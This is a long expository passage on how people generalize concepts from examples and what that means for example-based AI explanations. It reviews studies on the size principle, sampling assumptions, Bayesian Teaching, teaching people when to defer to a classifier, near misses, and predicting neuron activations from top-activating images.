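The Dalmatian problem comes from research on how children learn words. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) describes a child who hears an adult say "dog" as a Dalmatian runs past. The word could refer to Dalmatians, all dogs or all mammals. Children nevertheless learn such words from a few positive examples, usually without anyone systematically telling them what the words do not mean.

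The first experiment in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* gave adults either one example of a new word or three. The three examples came from a narrow category such as Dalmatians, a middle-level one such as dogs, or a broad one such as animals. Participants then decided which of 24 other objects the word applied to. After three narrow examples, they mostly applied the word only within the narrow category. After one example, they were less certain and more willing to extend the word to the middle level. Children aged three and four showed the same pattern less sharply. A learner who only ruled out concepts that didn't fit the examples would have responded the same way in both cases, because the single example and the three narrow ones fit the same concepts.

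However, in 2011 Spencer, Perone and colleagues found in three experiments that people generalized narrowly only when they saw the examples at the same time. People who saw them one after another did not narrow the concept, even when the number of examples rose from three to six. The Bayesian formula gives the same answer in both cases because it does not include timing. Spencer and colleagues attribute the effect to attention, memory and visual comparison, because seeing the examples together makes it easier to notice what they share.

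Interpretability tools usually display top-activating images side by side, the arrangement in which Spencer and colleagues found that people formed narrower concepts. Someone who learns about a model from the same examples one at a time may form a broader concept.

### Beliefs about how someone chose the examples

People may also take an intermediate view of sampling. Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization* (2012), illustrate this with someone learning how strong beer is. The first four beers might all contain about 4.6% alcohol, but two are the same brand and all are Australian. They are less informative than four independent draws, so the drinker shouldn't be too surprised by a Belgian beer at 8.5%. In the model that Navarro and colleagues propose, the learner treats each example as a random draw from the concept with probability θ, and otherwise as uninformative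 about the concept's size. For an example that fits hypothesis *h*, the likelihood is

$$P(x \mid h) = (1-\theta)\,\frac{1}{N} + \theta\,\frac{1}{|h|}$$

where *N* is the number of all possible items. Setting θ to 0 gives weak sampling, and setting it to 1 gives strong sampling.

In the first experiment, 22 students made judgments such as which temperatures a bacterium could survive. They saw a few known values, rated 24 others, and then repeated the ratings after seeing more known values. When the new examples left an edge of the observed range unchanged, a person assuming strong sampling should become more doubtful about values beyond that edge. Participants did, but their ratings fell by an average of only 2.3 percentage points each time. In a second experiment with 20 people, the average fall was 3.0 points.

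People varied widely around those averages. Most appeared to use a low value of θ, a few used strong sampling, and some did not narrow their judgments at all. One student with an estimated θ of 0.02 and another with 0.47 gave similar answers after three examples because the second had initially expected a wider range. Their answers diverged as they saw more examples. Similarly, two reviewers may agree about a feature after seeing three images and disagree after seeing twenty. A researcher has to vary the number of examples to tell whether a cautious person expects concepts to be small or assumes strong sampling.

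Even a little trust in random sampling could greatly change what people infer from a long page of examples. The table below shows the results of applying the mixed model to the original priors, with the 100 dogs as the only possible items. The same Dalmatian can appear more than once, to allow for longer pages.

| θ | P("dogs") after 3 Dalmatians | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
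| 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.004 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |

Simulations by Navarro and colleagues show the same pattern for ranges. With enough examples, every learner with θ above zero reaches the same conclusion as one who assumes strong sampling. The last column probably overstates how sure people would be, since someone who sees twenty nearly identical Dalmatians may give less weight to the later ones. Even so, a longer page of top-activating images could strengthen a wrong conclusion.

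A designer also can't assume that briefly describing how examples were selected will be enough to change how people generalize from them. In their second experiment, Navarro and colleagues told some participants that a local guide had offered them delicious fruit, and others that they had gathered it more or less at random. This made no detectable difference to θ, but with eight people in one group and twelve in the other, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Navarro and colleagues suspect the hint was too subtle.

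Xu and Tenenbaum had found a large effect in a separate 2007 study, using a more obvious difference in how the examples were chosen. Everyone saw three objects of the same narrow kind labelled with a new word. In one group, a teacher who knew the word had picked all three. In the other, participants saw the first object and then picked the other two themselves. Participants generalized the word more narrowly when the teacher had picked the examples. The standardized difference was 1.49 among 14 adults, but the confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 2.97.

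Lewis and Frank, in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* (2016), ran five replications of the original study. The first, run online with 195 people in the analysis, found a difference of only 0.17 (interval −0.17 to 0.51). Across all five, people were sensitive to who had chosen the examples, but less so than in the original study. Lewis and Frank suggest that the effect may have been weak in the first replication because participants had to imagine the teacher from a line of text. Someone reading an automatically generated explanation has even less reason to imagine a teacher.

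### Missing examples and helpful teachers

In the studies of word learning, a teacher often chooses the examples. In *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019) asked whether people also allow for mechanical limits on what they can see. In their first experiment, 100 students investigated which animals on an island had "plaxium blood". Everyone saw the same 20 small birds, all of which had it. Half the students learned that the expedition had only had time to sample small birds, and the other half that it had kept only animals that tested positive for plaxium.

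How the animals were selected affects what people can infer from the ones that are missing. If the expedition sampled only small birds, it could not have found a mouse with plaxium blood even if every mouse had it. If it kept every kind of animal that tested positive, the absence of mice suggests that mice lack the property. Students in the second group were less willing to extend the property to other animals, including pigeons, owls and mice.

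Hayes and colleagues then gave some students five explicit counterexamples, such as an eagle and a frog without plaxium blood. Students who believed that the expedition had sampled only small birds generalized much less after seeing them. The counterexamples made no clear difference to the other students, who had already taken the absence of other animals as a sign that the property was limited.

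A second experiment, with 225 people online, used rocks on an imaginary planet. Some participants learned that a robot's claw could pick up only small rocks. Others learned that a camera had selected rocks containing plaxium. After two examples, the groups did not clearly differ. After six and after twelve, people in the camera group were much less willing than those in the claw group to expect plaxium in large rocks. The size principle predicts this, because the longer a run of small rocks gets, the less likely it is to be a coincidence.

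People were less consistent in accounting for rarity. If large rocks are rare, their absence from the camera's sample is weak evidence, so the difference between the groups should shrink. Hayes and colleagues found no clear sign of this in a third experiment with 789 people, and three similar experiments gave essentially the same result. Participants were, however, more willing to extend the property to large rocks when large rocks were rare, whatever the reason for the selection.

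Top-activating images are selected by two filters. An image has to activate the feature, as a rock had to contain plaxium to trigger the camera, and it has to activate it more strongly than almost every other image. Viewers who think only about the first filter will take the absence of poodles as evidence that the feature doesn't respond to poodles. It might help to tell viewers how many other images activate the feature and to show some of the weaker ones. The rock experiments suggest that the instructions should be explicit, since participants had to pass a comprehension test on how the rocks were selected before they saw any.

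A nearest-neighbour explanation shows cases chosen because they resemble the input, so viewers cannot tell from it how the model treats dissimilar cases. A viewer who takes three similar patients as a random sample of everyone the model classifies as diabetic will form too narrow an idea of whom it flags.

Counterexamples can help, but people do not always use them as the Bayesian account suggests. In *Increasing Diversity of Contrast Examples Decreases Generalization from a Probabilistic Target Set*, Bosch studied properties that only some members of a group had. People extended such a property less widely when the contrasting examples were more diverse, and their assumptions about how the examples were sampled made no difference. When every member had the property, the diversity of the contrasting examples did not affect whether people extended it to new members. Images that do not activate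 a feature may therefore influence viewers more when the feature responds unreliably to the concept it seems to represent.

Examples from a helpful teacher carry more information than random ones, because the teacher has chosen them to be understood. Patrick Shafto, Noah Goodman and Griffiths developed a theory of this in 2014. Its core, in simplified form, is a pair of equations, where *d* is the set of examples:

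$$P_{teacher}(d \mid h) \propto P_{learner}(h \mid d)$$

$$P_{learner}(h \mid d) \propto P_{teacher}(d \mid h)\,P(h)$$

The teacher prefers examples that will lead the learner to the right concept, and the learner interprets them knowing this. A teacher who wanted to convey "dogs" would include a poodle and a beagle, so if the teacher shows three Dalmatians instead, that suggests the concept excludes poodles.

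This assumption can also stop people from looking further. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) tested how a demonstration affected the way preschool children explored a new toy. As Lewis and Frank describe the result, children found fewer of the toy's other functions when a knowledgeable teacher had demonstrated one of them than when someone had seemed to discover it by accident. The children appeared to assume that a teacher would have shown them anything else worth knowing.

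A second example can make people extend a property either more or less widely, depending on how they think the examples were chosen. Hayes and colleagues cite work in which people learned that hawks had some property and then that eagles had it too. The effect of adding eagles depended on whether people believed the examples came at random or from a helpful teacher.

A sorting procedure selects top-activating images without regard to what the viewer will conclude. A viewer who assumes that a researcher picked the images to convey the concept will give too much weight to what they leave out. Bayesian Teaching, a method for selecting explanatory examples, tries to justify that assumption by using a model of the learner to choose the examples.

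### Numbers, rules and exceptions

The same reasoning applies to concepts that don't depend on visual similarity. In the number game, a participant sees a few numbers between 1 and 100 that belong to a hidden concept, and judges which others belong. The concept might be a rule, such as "multiples of ten", or a range, such as "numbers from 50 to 65", and the number 60 fits both. Tenenbaum found that a Bayesian model with both kinds of hypothesis matched people's answers closely.

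*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared people with language models on 258 experiments from 100 papers, including the number game. In one trial, participants saw 15, 39 and 35, and judged whether the program that had produced them was likely to produce 41. Only two of the 11 participants said yes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each answered ten times, and said yes every time because all the numbers were odd. Wu and colleagues suggest that people and models handle uncertainty differently, with people hedging between "odd numbers" and concepts based on closeness, such as "numbers in the teens and thirties", while models commit to the first compact rule that fits.

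The size principle supports the people's caution. There are 50 odd numbers up to 100, but only 20 numbers from 10 to 19 and from 30 to 39. Even if "odd numbers" starts out ten times as plausible as "teens and thirties", three random examples that fit both reduce the probability of "odd numbers" to 0.39 when those are the only options. The models' answer would make sense if they considered only simple mathematical rules, or gave little weight to the size of each concept.

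This is an extreme case, which Wu and colleagues selected from trials where the models disagreed with a clear human majority. Even across all the text experiments, though, the best of the 50 models explained on average 59% of the variation in people's mean responses, compared with a human reference of 93%. Those models date from April 2024 to April 2026, and newer ones may do better. Wu and colleagues mention piloting experiments as one possible use for models that simulate people. Anyone who pilots an explanation on a language model should check that people extend its examples as far as the model does.

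People also apply simple patterns too broadly, especially when they try to explain what they see. Asking people to explain why something belongs to a category often helps them learn, because it encourages them to look for a broad pattern. But in 2013 Joseph Williams, Tania Lombrozo and Bob Rehder reported two experiments on learning to classify objects or individuals in which explaining made learning worse when the most obvious pattern had exceptions. People overgeneralized the pattern to cases that did not follow it.

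In the Bayesian account, a counterexample rules out a hypothesis unless the learner allows for errors or exceptions. But the people who were explaining seem to have valued a pattern for how much it covered, even as evidence against it accumulated. This is a particular risk with example-based explanations because they leave people to explain the model to themselves. Someone labeling a feature after seeing eighteen dogs and two shaggy rugs may write "dogs" and dismiss the rugs as noise, although the rugs could be the best evidence that the feature responds to fur.

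## Choosing examples with a model of the person who will see them

People can infer different concepts from the same examples, so a designer who could predict what a particular viewer would infer could choose examples that lead that viewer to the right concept. In Bayesian Teaching, designers try to do this by testing candidate examples on a simulated learner, a program that stands in for the viewer. The method builds on Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths's theory of helpful teachers.

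### How Bayesian Teaching works

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, divide the method into four parts. The target inference, Θ, is what the viewer should conclude about the AI, such as which label it will give a photograph. The explanation, *x*, is whatever the viewer sees, in this case a set of examples. The learner model takes an explanation and returns the probability of each conclusion. The teacher model then uses those probabilities to choose an explanation:

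$$P_{T}(x \mid \Theta) = \frac{P_{L}(\Theta \mid x)\,P(x)}{\sum_{x'} P_{L}(\Theta \mid x')\,P(x')}$$

Here *P<sub>L</sub>*(Θ | *x*) is the probability that the simulated learner reaches the target after seeing *x*. *P(x)* lets the designer favour some explanations in advance, for instance because they are short. The sum runs over all candidate explanations. The teacher can pick one at random in proportion to these probabilities, or take the most probable one.

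Imagine a feature that responds to all dogs, and a simulated learner who starts with a probability of 0.8 for "dogs" and 0.2 for "Dalmatians" and treats pictures as random draws from the concept. If the designer has no preference among three candidate pages, the formula gives:

| Candidate page | Learner's probability of "dogs" | Probability of choosing the page |
|---|---|---|
| A Dalmatian, a poodle and a beagle | 1 | 0.78 |
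| One Dalmatian | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Three Dalmatians | 0.004 | 0.003 |

Bayesian Teaching would almost never choose the three Dalmatians, although they would fill the page if the feature responded most strongly to that breed.

Yang, Folke and Shafto argue that every method of explanation assumes some kind of learner, even if its designers never mention one. The prototypes that Kim and colleagues select, for example, suit a learner who can reconstruct the distribution of the data from a few typical cases. If researchers write the learner as a program, they can check whether real people draw the same conclusions as the program.

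### A test with an image classifier

In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) tried the method on ResNet-50, a neural network that classifies photographs, using images from the ImageNet collection. The final analysis included 631 people, who read that a robot classified images and sometimes made mistakes, then completed 150 trials without feedback. On each trial, they saw a photograph and chose which of two labels the robot would give it. The robot was right on 50 trials and wrong on 100.

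One photograph showed a barn that the classifier had labelled "flagpole". The target inference was therefore "flagpole", and the examples were two training pictures of flagpoles and two of barns. The researchers built the simulated learner from the classifier itself, replacing its last layer with one that can learn a category from two pictures. This learner converts each picture into a list of numbers, roughly averages the two examples of each category, and calculates how well the new photograph fits each average. In the terms of category research, it is a prototype learner. Its probability of choosing the target label is

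$$P_{L} = \frac{F_{target}}{F_{target} + F_{other}}$$

where *F<sub>target</sub>* and *F<sub>other</sub>* measure how well the photograph fits the two examples of each label. There were about 10<sup>11</sup> possible sets of four pictures per trial, and a search of a million was usually enough to find sets at every level of helpfulness. Yang and colleagues called a set helpful if it gave the simulated learner a probability above 0.8 of choosing the target label.

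The 15 conditions combined three choices. Participants saw either real category names or just "Category A" and "Category B". They saw helpful examples, "random" examples or no examples. The images were either plain or overlaid with one of two styles of saliency map, which marks the pixels that most influenced the classifier. The researchers left out the combinations with neither names nor examples, where people could only have guessed.

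The main comparison was between 76 people who saw only the photograph and the category names and 66 who also saw helpful examples and saliency maps. Their predictions matched the classifier's output at these rates:

| Trials | No explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Classifier wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Classifier right | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Explanations made people better at predicting errors and worse at predicting correct answers. Even people with full explanations did worse than chance on the errors, since tossing a coin would score 50% in every row.

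The overall improvement also depends on how often the classifier was wrong. If the same rates held for a classifier that was right 90% of the time, full explanations would lower fidelity from about 80% to 75%. They would raise it only if the classifier was wrong in more than about 36% of cases. These explanations might therefore suit someone searching for a model's faults better than someone using a reliable model every day.

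The improvement on errors came from the saliency maps. Across all conditions, maps raised the odds of a correct prediction by about half when the classifier was wrong, and cut them by about 40% when it was right. Showing examples made no significant difference in either case. Helpful examples roughly doubled the odds of a correct prediction compared with "random" ones when the classifier was right, but had no significant advantage when it was wrong.

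Even that advantage may be larger than the true benefit of choosing examples well. Yang and colleagues spread the "random" sets evenly across the range of simulated helpfulness instead of drawing pictures purely at random, so about half the sets would have led the simulated learner to the wrong label. Some of the difference could therefore come from the harm done by misleading examples.

In a separate study, 74 people chose which of two pairs of examples they thought had influenced the classifier more. They picked the helpful pair 53% of the time over random pictures of the category, and 64% of the time over pictures chosen to mislead. The simulated learner was better at identifying bad examples than at improving on random ones.

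### Expecting the model to agree

People who saw no explanation predicted 85% of the classifier's correct answers but only 33% of its errors. Belief projection would produce this pattern, since people recognize most of the photographs and expect the classifier to label them correctly too. Someone who recognized every photograph and always expected the classifier to give the same answer would predict all of its correct answers and none of its errors.

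Stronger evidence comes from comparing pairs of categories that most people can tell apart, such as barn and flagpole, with pairs that many cannot, such as Border terrier and Norwich terrier. Seven raters judged whether they could match each pair of category names to the pictures. When the classifier was right, participants' odds of predicting its answer correctly were three times as high for pairs familiar to all seven raters as for pairs familiar to none. When it was wrong, their odds were about 60% lower for the familiar pairs. People expected the classifier to succeed where they would have succeeded themselves. However, the same pattern could arise if some participants named what was in the photograph and forgot that they were supposed to predict the classifier's answer.

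Saliency maps and examples both weakened the effect of familiarity. A map might show that the classifier had focused on a barn's weathervane and largely ignored the building, but only someone who knows what barns look like would take this as a sign that the classifier may be wrong. Examples helped most when the categories were unfamiliar and the classifier was right. They may have taught people to distinguish two breeds of terrier, and people could then assume that the classifier could distinguish them too. If so, the examples improved people's predictions without giving them any information specific to the classifier.

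The simulated learner may have failed on the classifier's errors because it did not project any beliefs. Its formula treats the two labels as equally likely until it sees the examples. Consider a set of examples that favours "flagpole" over "barn" by four to one. The simulated learner gives "flagpole" a probability of 0.8. A person who can see a barn, and is initially 90% sure that the robot will answer "barn", should raise the probability of "flagpole" only from 0.10 to

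$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 0.31$$

That person will still predict "barn", even after reasoning correctly from the examples.

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, added the missing starting belief to the learner model and tested the result in a preregistered study of 89 photographs. The starting beliefs came from a control group of 41 people who predicted the classifier's labels without explanations and expected it to be correct on 73% of trials. Other participants marked the parts of each photograph they considered important for each label. The new model compares the classifier's saliency map with these markings and uses Shepard's exponential rule for generalization to shift its prediction towards the label whose markings are more similar.

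Across the photographs, this model's predicted fidelity correlated at 0.86 with the fidelity of 46 people who saw the maps. The model also predicted their answers better than the starting beliefs alone did. By contrast, the paper reports that the predictions of the 2021 simulated learner correlated only weakly with human data. The new model has been tested only on saliency maps, and it needs people to mark every photograph in advance. A version for examples would need another way to measure what people expect the classifier's examples to look like.

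### Teaching people when to defer

It may be enough for a user to know when to accept a model's answer and when to ignore it, without being able to predict every output. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) presents a method for choosing examples that teach this.

Their simulated person starts with a habit, such as deferring to the AI whenever they feel unsure. Each taught case replaces that habit within a region around that case. If a new case falls inside any of these regions, the person follows the lessons of the taught cases whose regions contain it, giving more weight to the more similar ones. Otherwise, the person falls back on the habit. This resembles the generalized context model, except that each example's influence stops abruptly at the edge of its region.

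The algorithm starts with no lessons and repeatedly adds the case and region that would most reduce the errors of the person and AI together. In one version, every case in a region must call for the same decision. The researchers proved that the lessons chosen this way achieve at least 63% of the improvement from the best set of the same size. The proof covers the cases used to choose the lessons and assumes that the person learns exactly as the simulation does.

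In each lesson, a participant answered a question, then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer. They also saw two contrasting cases, one just inside the region where the lesson applied and one just outside it, along with the region's most important words. Finally, they wrote down a rule about when to trust the AI.

The experiment used questions about Wikipedia passages and a simulated AI that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. Fifty people received nine lessons and then took a 15-question test, where they could either answer a question themselves or use the AI's answer without seeing it. Another 50 learned from cases selected with LIME, a method that estimates which words influenced a model, and did not see the contrasting cases. A third group of 50 had no lessons but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

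Half of the people taught with the new method wrote down the right lessons, compared with 14 of the 50 in the LIME group. Another 14 people taught with the new method wrote rules that were too broad or too narrow, or that were about the type of question instead of its topic. For example, one wrote that the AI was "good at people" when the correct topic was musicians. The remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant. The experiment cannot show how much of the advantage over LIME came from better cases, because only the new method included the contrasting pairs and the description of each region.

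Lessons did not clearly improve performance overall. People taught with the new method scored 58.2 and people without lessons scored 57.6, on a scale of how closely the words of an answer match the correct one. The taught group did better when people chose to answer for themselves (67.6 against 57.6) but worse when they let the AI answer (50.7 against 57.8). The untaught group had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers. Among the people taught with the new method, those who wrote accurate lessons scored 62.8 and the others 53.5, although more careful people may have been better at both tasks.

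Real models may be harder to teach people about. Mozannar and colleagues had first examined a real question-answering model and found only a few small regions of error, so they built an AI whose mistakes followed clear topics. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) later introduced a method in which a language model describes each region in words, so that people no longer have to work out the rule themselves.

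*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) examines why that later method had improved people's accuracy with an image model but not with a language model answering exam questions. Part of the problem may be using accuracy as the measure, because someone can correctly decide not to trust the AI and still get the question wrong. When Stringham and colleagues instead tested whether people could anticipate the language model's errors, teaching helped. In the 2021 experiment, too, a low score could reflect a poor understanding of the AI or difficulty with the questions.

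### Near misses

The contrasting cases in those lessons are similar to near misses, which Patrick Winston introduced in 1970 for teaching concepts to machines. A near miss lies outside a concept but closely resembles its members. For example, two separate pillars supporting a block form an arch. If the pillars touch, the structure is a near miss, and comparing it with the arch shows that an arch needs a gap between its pillars.

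In theory, a near miss can be far more informative than an arbitrary counterexample. If the images that most strongly activate a feature all show robins in the snow, the feature might respond to robins, small birds or snow. Finding that it is inactive on an empty green lawn rules out none of these, but finding that it is inactive on a wren in the snow rules out small birds and snow, leaving only robins.

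*Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming Based on a Near Miss Approach* (Rabold, Siebers and Schmid, 2021) presents an algorithm that generates near misses for models that have learned explicit logical rules. The algorithm changes part of a rule and looks for a real case that fits the altered version. For example, the rule for "grandfather" requires a male parent of a parent. Changing "male" to "female" produces a grandmother, and reversing both parent relations produces a grandson.

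In one study, 73 people compared rules, examples, near misses and "far misses", which differ more from the concept than near misses do. For family relations, people chose the rule in 43% of comparisons, the example in 37%, the near miss in 17% and the far miss in 3%. For arches, which they could see, they preferred the example to the rule, and their favourite combination was an example with a near miss.

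Participants rated near misses highest for showing what a concept excludes. On a five-point scale, near misses averaged 4.30 for this purpose in the family task, compared with 3.67 for far misses and 2.95 for the rule. For understanding the concept in general, near misses averaged 2.93, compared with 4.97 for the rule. With arches, near and far misses were almost equally good at showing what the concept excludes (3.95 and 3.82).

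These are opinions about usefulness. Rabold and colleagues suggest that near misses could help people avoid false positives, but they did not ask anyone to classify new cases. *Explaining with Attribute-based and Relational Near Misses* (2023) applies the idea to distinguishing expressions of pain from disgust, and compares near and far misses by the length of the explanations they produce. Shorter explanations may be easier to read, but length does not measure what readers learn.

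There is better evidence that people learn from contrast in general. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment in which 628 people worked on recommending exercises. Some explanations listed the reasons for the AI's choice. Others explained why that choice was better than the one predicted by a model of how an average person answers. People who saw the second kind improved more at making decisions without the AI.

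Contrasts with a predicted human answer led to more learning than contrasts with a random one, but the difference was only marginally significant, so predicting the answer may not have been essential. Participants were learning to recommend exercises, not to predict an AI, and they read written comparisons instead of studying near misses. The result supports testing whether near misses help people predict an AI better than arbitrary counterexamples do.

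### When the simulated learner is wrong

Carefully chosen examples can still fail if the viewer judges similarity differently from the simulated learner. Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, tested this with 480 people. A machine teacher received items arranged on a grid and revealed the label of one item from each class. Participants saw the items in a different arrangement and labelled the rest. The researchers varied how much the arrangements differed to control how well the teacher's similarity judgments matched the participant's.

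People generally learned more from a teacher whose arrangement was closer to theirs. A teacher who made no labelling errors but had an alignment score of 0.3 produced about the same accuracy as one who mislabelled 40% of the items but had a score of 0.8. The researchers varied the error rates afterwards, in their analysis. The teacher assumed that participants would copy the label of the nearest revealed item, but some did not. When each class occupied a column of the grid, several people filled in tile-like patterns instead.

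Yang and colleagues' simulated learner carries a similar risk because it shares the classifier's internal representation of images. Examples that rely on similarities a person would never notice could teach the simulated learner but not the person. The researchers found that people and the classifier tended to have trouble with the same categories. This is somewhat reassuring, but people and a classifier can confuse the same two categories for different reasons.

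Mozannar and colleagues used simulated people to test what happens when a teacher has the wrong information. After 30 lessons, these were the gaps in accuracy between the simulated person and someone who always made the best choice about deferring:

| What the teacher knew | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Everything about the person | 6.4 |
| Everything except the person's initial habit | 6.9 |
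| Everything, but the person applied lessons too widely or narrowly | 9.7 |
| Everything except where the person makes mistakes | 13.5 |
| No lessons given | 16.7 |

Knowing where the person makes mistakes mattered most, yet the researchers chose the lessons for their human experiment without that information. The simulation probably underestimates the importance of initial habits. It assumes that a lesson completely replaces the habit within its region, but real participants often failed to follow even accurate rules they had written down themselves.

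Tailoring examples is also difficult because one explanation usually has many viewers. In simulations by Sucholutsky and colleagues, a teacher who tailored examples to a single student was very effective, but average accuracy fell rapidly as the class sharing one set of examples grew larger and more varied.

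## Predicting what activates a feature from its strongest examples

Researchers who study the inside of a network usually look at the images that activate a feature most strongly, and rarely tailor examples to a viewer. Since 2020, several experiments have tested whether people can use those images to predict what else will activate the feature. People scored well in the first tests, but later work showed that they could get some answers right without knowing what the feature responds to.

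### Picking the stronger of two images

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the forced-choice task that most of these experiments use. One side of the screen shows reference images that strongly activate a unit, a component built into the network, such as one channel of a layer. The other side shows reference images that activate it weakly. Each side usually has nine images. Two new photographs appear in the middle, one a strong activator and the other a weak one, and the participant has to pick the strong one. Someone who guesses will be right half the time.

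Borowski and colleagues tested units of GoogLeNet, an early image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. The reference images were either real photographs, which the researchers included only as a baseline, or synthetic images, which a program creates by repeatedly adjusting the pixels to make the unit more active. In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% of the time with synthetic images. They were also more confident with photographs and, when correct, answered 3.7 seconds faster on average. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to chance.

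These results seem to contradict Mann's view that synthetic images make better examples because they have fewer inert properties, but inert properties can help in this task. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. The photographs that activate it most would probably show birds, so a viewer could not tell whether feathers, beaks or a green background mattered. But the correct new photograph would probably show a bird too, and any of those guesses could lead the viewer to it. A synthetic image of nothing but feathers would remove most of these clues. Another possible explanation, from *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) and based on GoogLeNet's last layer, is that these synthetic images are processed along very different paths from photographs for most of the network.

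A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of reference images. With a single strong activator and no weak ones, accuracy was 73% for photographs and 65% for synthetic images. Showing nine images instead of one, and adding weak activators, tended to help. People who knew about image networks did not differ significantly from lay people (p = 0.44), although an experiment this small could easily miss a moderate difference. Their expertise was also in networks, not in the subjects of the photographs.

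Borowski and colleagues designed the task to bring out people's best performance, so 92% is closer to a ceiling than to a typical score.

### Predicting the effect of hiding part of an image

Someone who knows which part of an image activates a unit should be able to predict how covering that part will affect the activation. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this with five groups of 50 online participants. Each participant saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit of GoogLeNet, with a square covering a different part of each copy. One square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more.

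If the photograph showed a robin in the snow, one copy might hide the robin and the other a patch of snow. Someone who thought the unit responds to birds would choose differently from someone who thought it responds to snow, although both could do equally well in the original task.

People without reference images were right 60% of the time. They may have assumed that a unit responds to the main object in a photograph, which would often be correct. Reference images raised accuracy only to 66% or 67%. Results were similar for photographs, synthetic images, a mixture of the two, and photographs that the researchers had blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. The type of reference image also mattered little for two of the researchers, who took the test as experts.

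In the original task, reference photographs raised accuracy from near chance to 92%. People therefore seem to learn from a unit's strongest images which kinds of photograph activate it, but much less about what in those photographs causes the activation.

### Less extreme images

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues used the forced-choice task to compare nine image models. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, with about 30 people judging each unit, and 76,000 of the responses passed their quality checks. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on 400 million images, and others on about one million. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. Neither larger models nor models with more training data were easier to understand than GoogLeNet.

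These scores cover only a tiny part of each unit's behaviour. The researchers took the reference photographs from the 180 that activated each unit most strongly and the correct answers from the next 20. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs, so all of these images came from the top 0.02%. *Don't trust your eyes* makes a similar objection to the original experiment, which used two carefully selected photographs in each trial instead of random ones. It also shows theoretically that whenever a viewer predicts one unit correctly, there is another possible unit for which the same viewer would be wrong.

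Zimmermann and colleagues then made the test harder for two models, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on captioned images. They kept the same kind of reference images but took the new photographs from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, and fell further at the 95th and 85th. With synthetic reference images, accuracy was close to chance even at the 99th percentile. A photograph at that level still activates the unit more strongly than about 99% of photographs do, but about 12,800 others activate it even more.

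The harder test is a better check on whether people have inferred the right extension. Consider again a unit that responds to all dogs but whose strongest activators all show Dalmatians. Three viewers might infer three different concepts and make these choices:

| New photographs | "Dalmatians" | "Dogs" | "Black-and-white animals" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatian or truck | Dalmatian | Dalmatian | Dalmatian |
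| Brown poodle or truck | neither fits | poodle | neither fits |
| Brown poodle or zebra | neither fits | poodle | zebra |

All three viewers pass the easy test in the first row. When the test uses a less extreme activator, such as the poodle, only the viewer who inferred "dogs" has a concept that covers it. But the viewer who inferred "Dalmatians" may still pick the poodle because it looks more like a Dalmatian than a truck does, so even the harder test can miss an undergeneralization.

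Part of the drop in accuracy may instead come from viewers overlooking the feature in weaker activators. For example, a viewer who had correctly inferred "dogs" could miss a small dog in the corner of a street scene. The unit might also respond to something other than dogs at lower activations. Zimmermann and colleagues argue against this second explanation because activations have a single peak and taper off smoothly towards the strongest images. However, they show this for 15 units of GoogLeNet, while the harder test used other models. Two kinds of image could also produce one smooth peak if their activations overlapped.

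A unit's score in the easy test poorly predicted how far its score would fall in the harder ones. So even if a researcher keeps only the units that people understand best from extreme examples, people may still be unable to predict the ordinary behaviour of some of those units.

### Right answers by elimination

Viewers can also pick the right photograph without learning anything from the strong activators. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) shows a trial in which the weak activators make it obvious that the unit does not detect corn. A viewer can then rule out a new photograph of corn and choose the other one without knowing what the unit does respond to.

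To find out how much this matters, Colin and colleagues kept the weak activators but replaced the strong ones with photographs from the middle of the ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000. These carry little or no information about what activates the unit. Accuracy should have fallen to 50% if the task measured only understanding, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 (62 people, confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%) and 53.6% for the model ViT-B/32 (46 people, 51.3% to 55.9%).

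This fits Borowski and colleagues' finding that people were close to chance without any reference images, since people need to see weak activators to answer by elimination. Elimination also can't explain the scores of 73% and 65% that people reached when they saw only a single strong activator.

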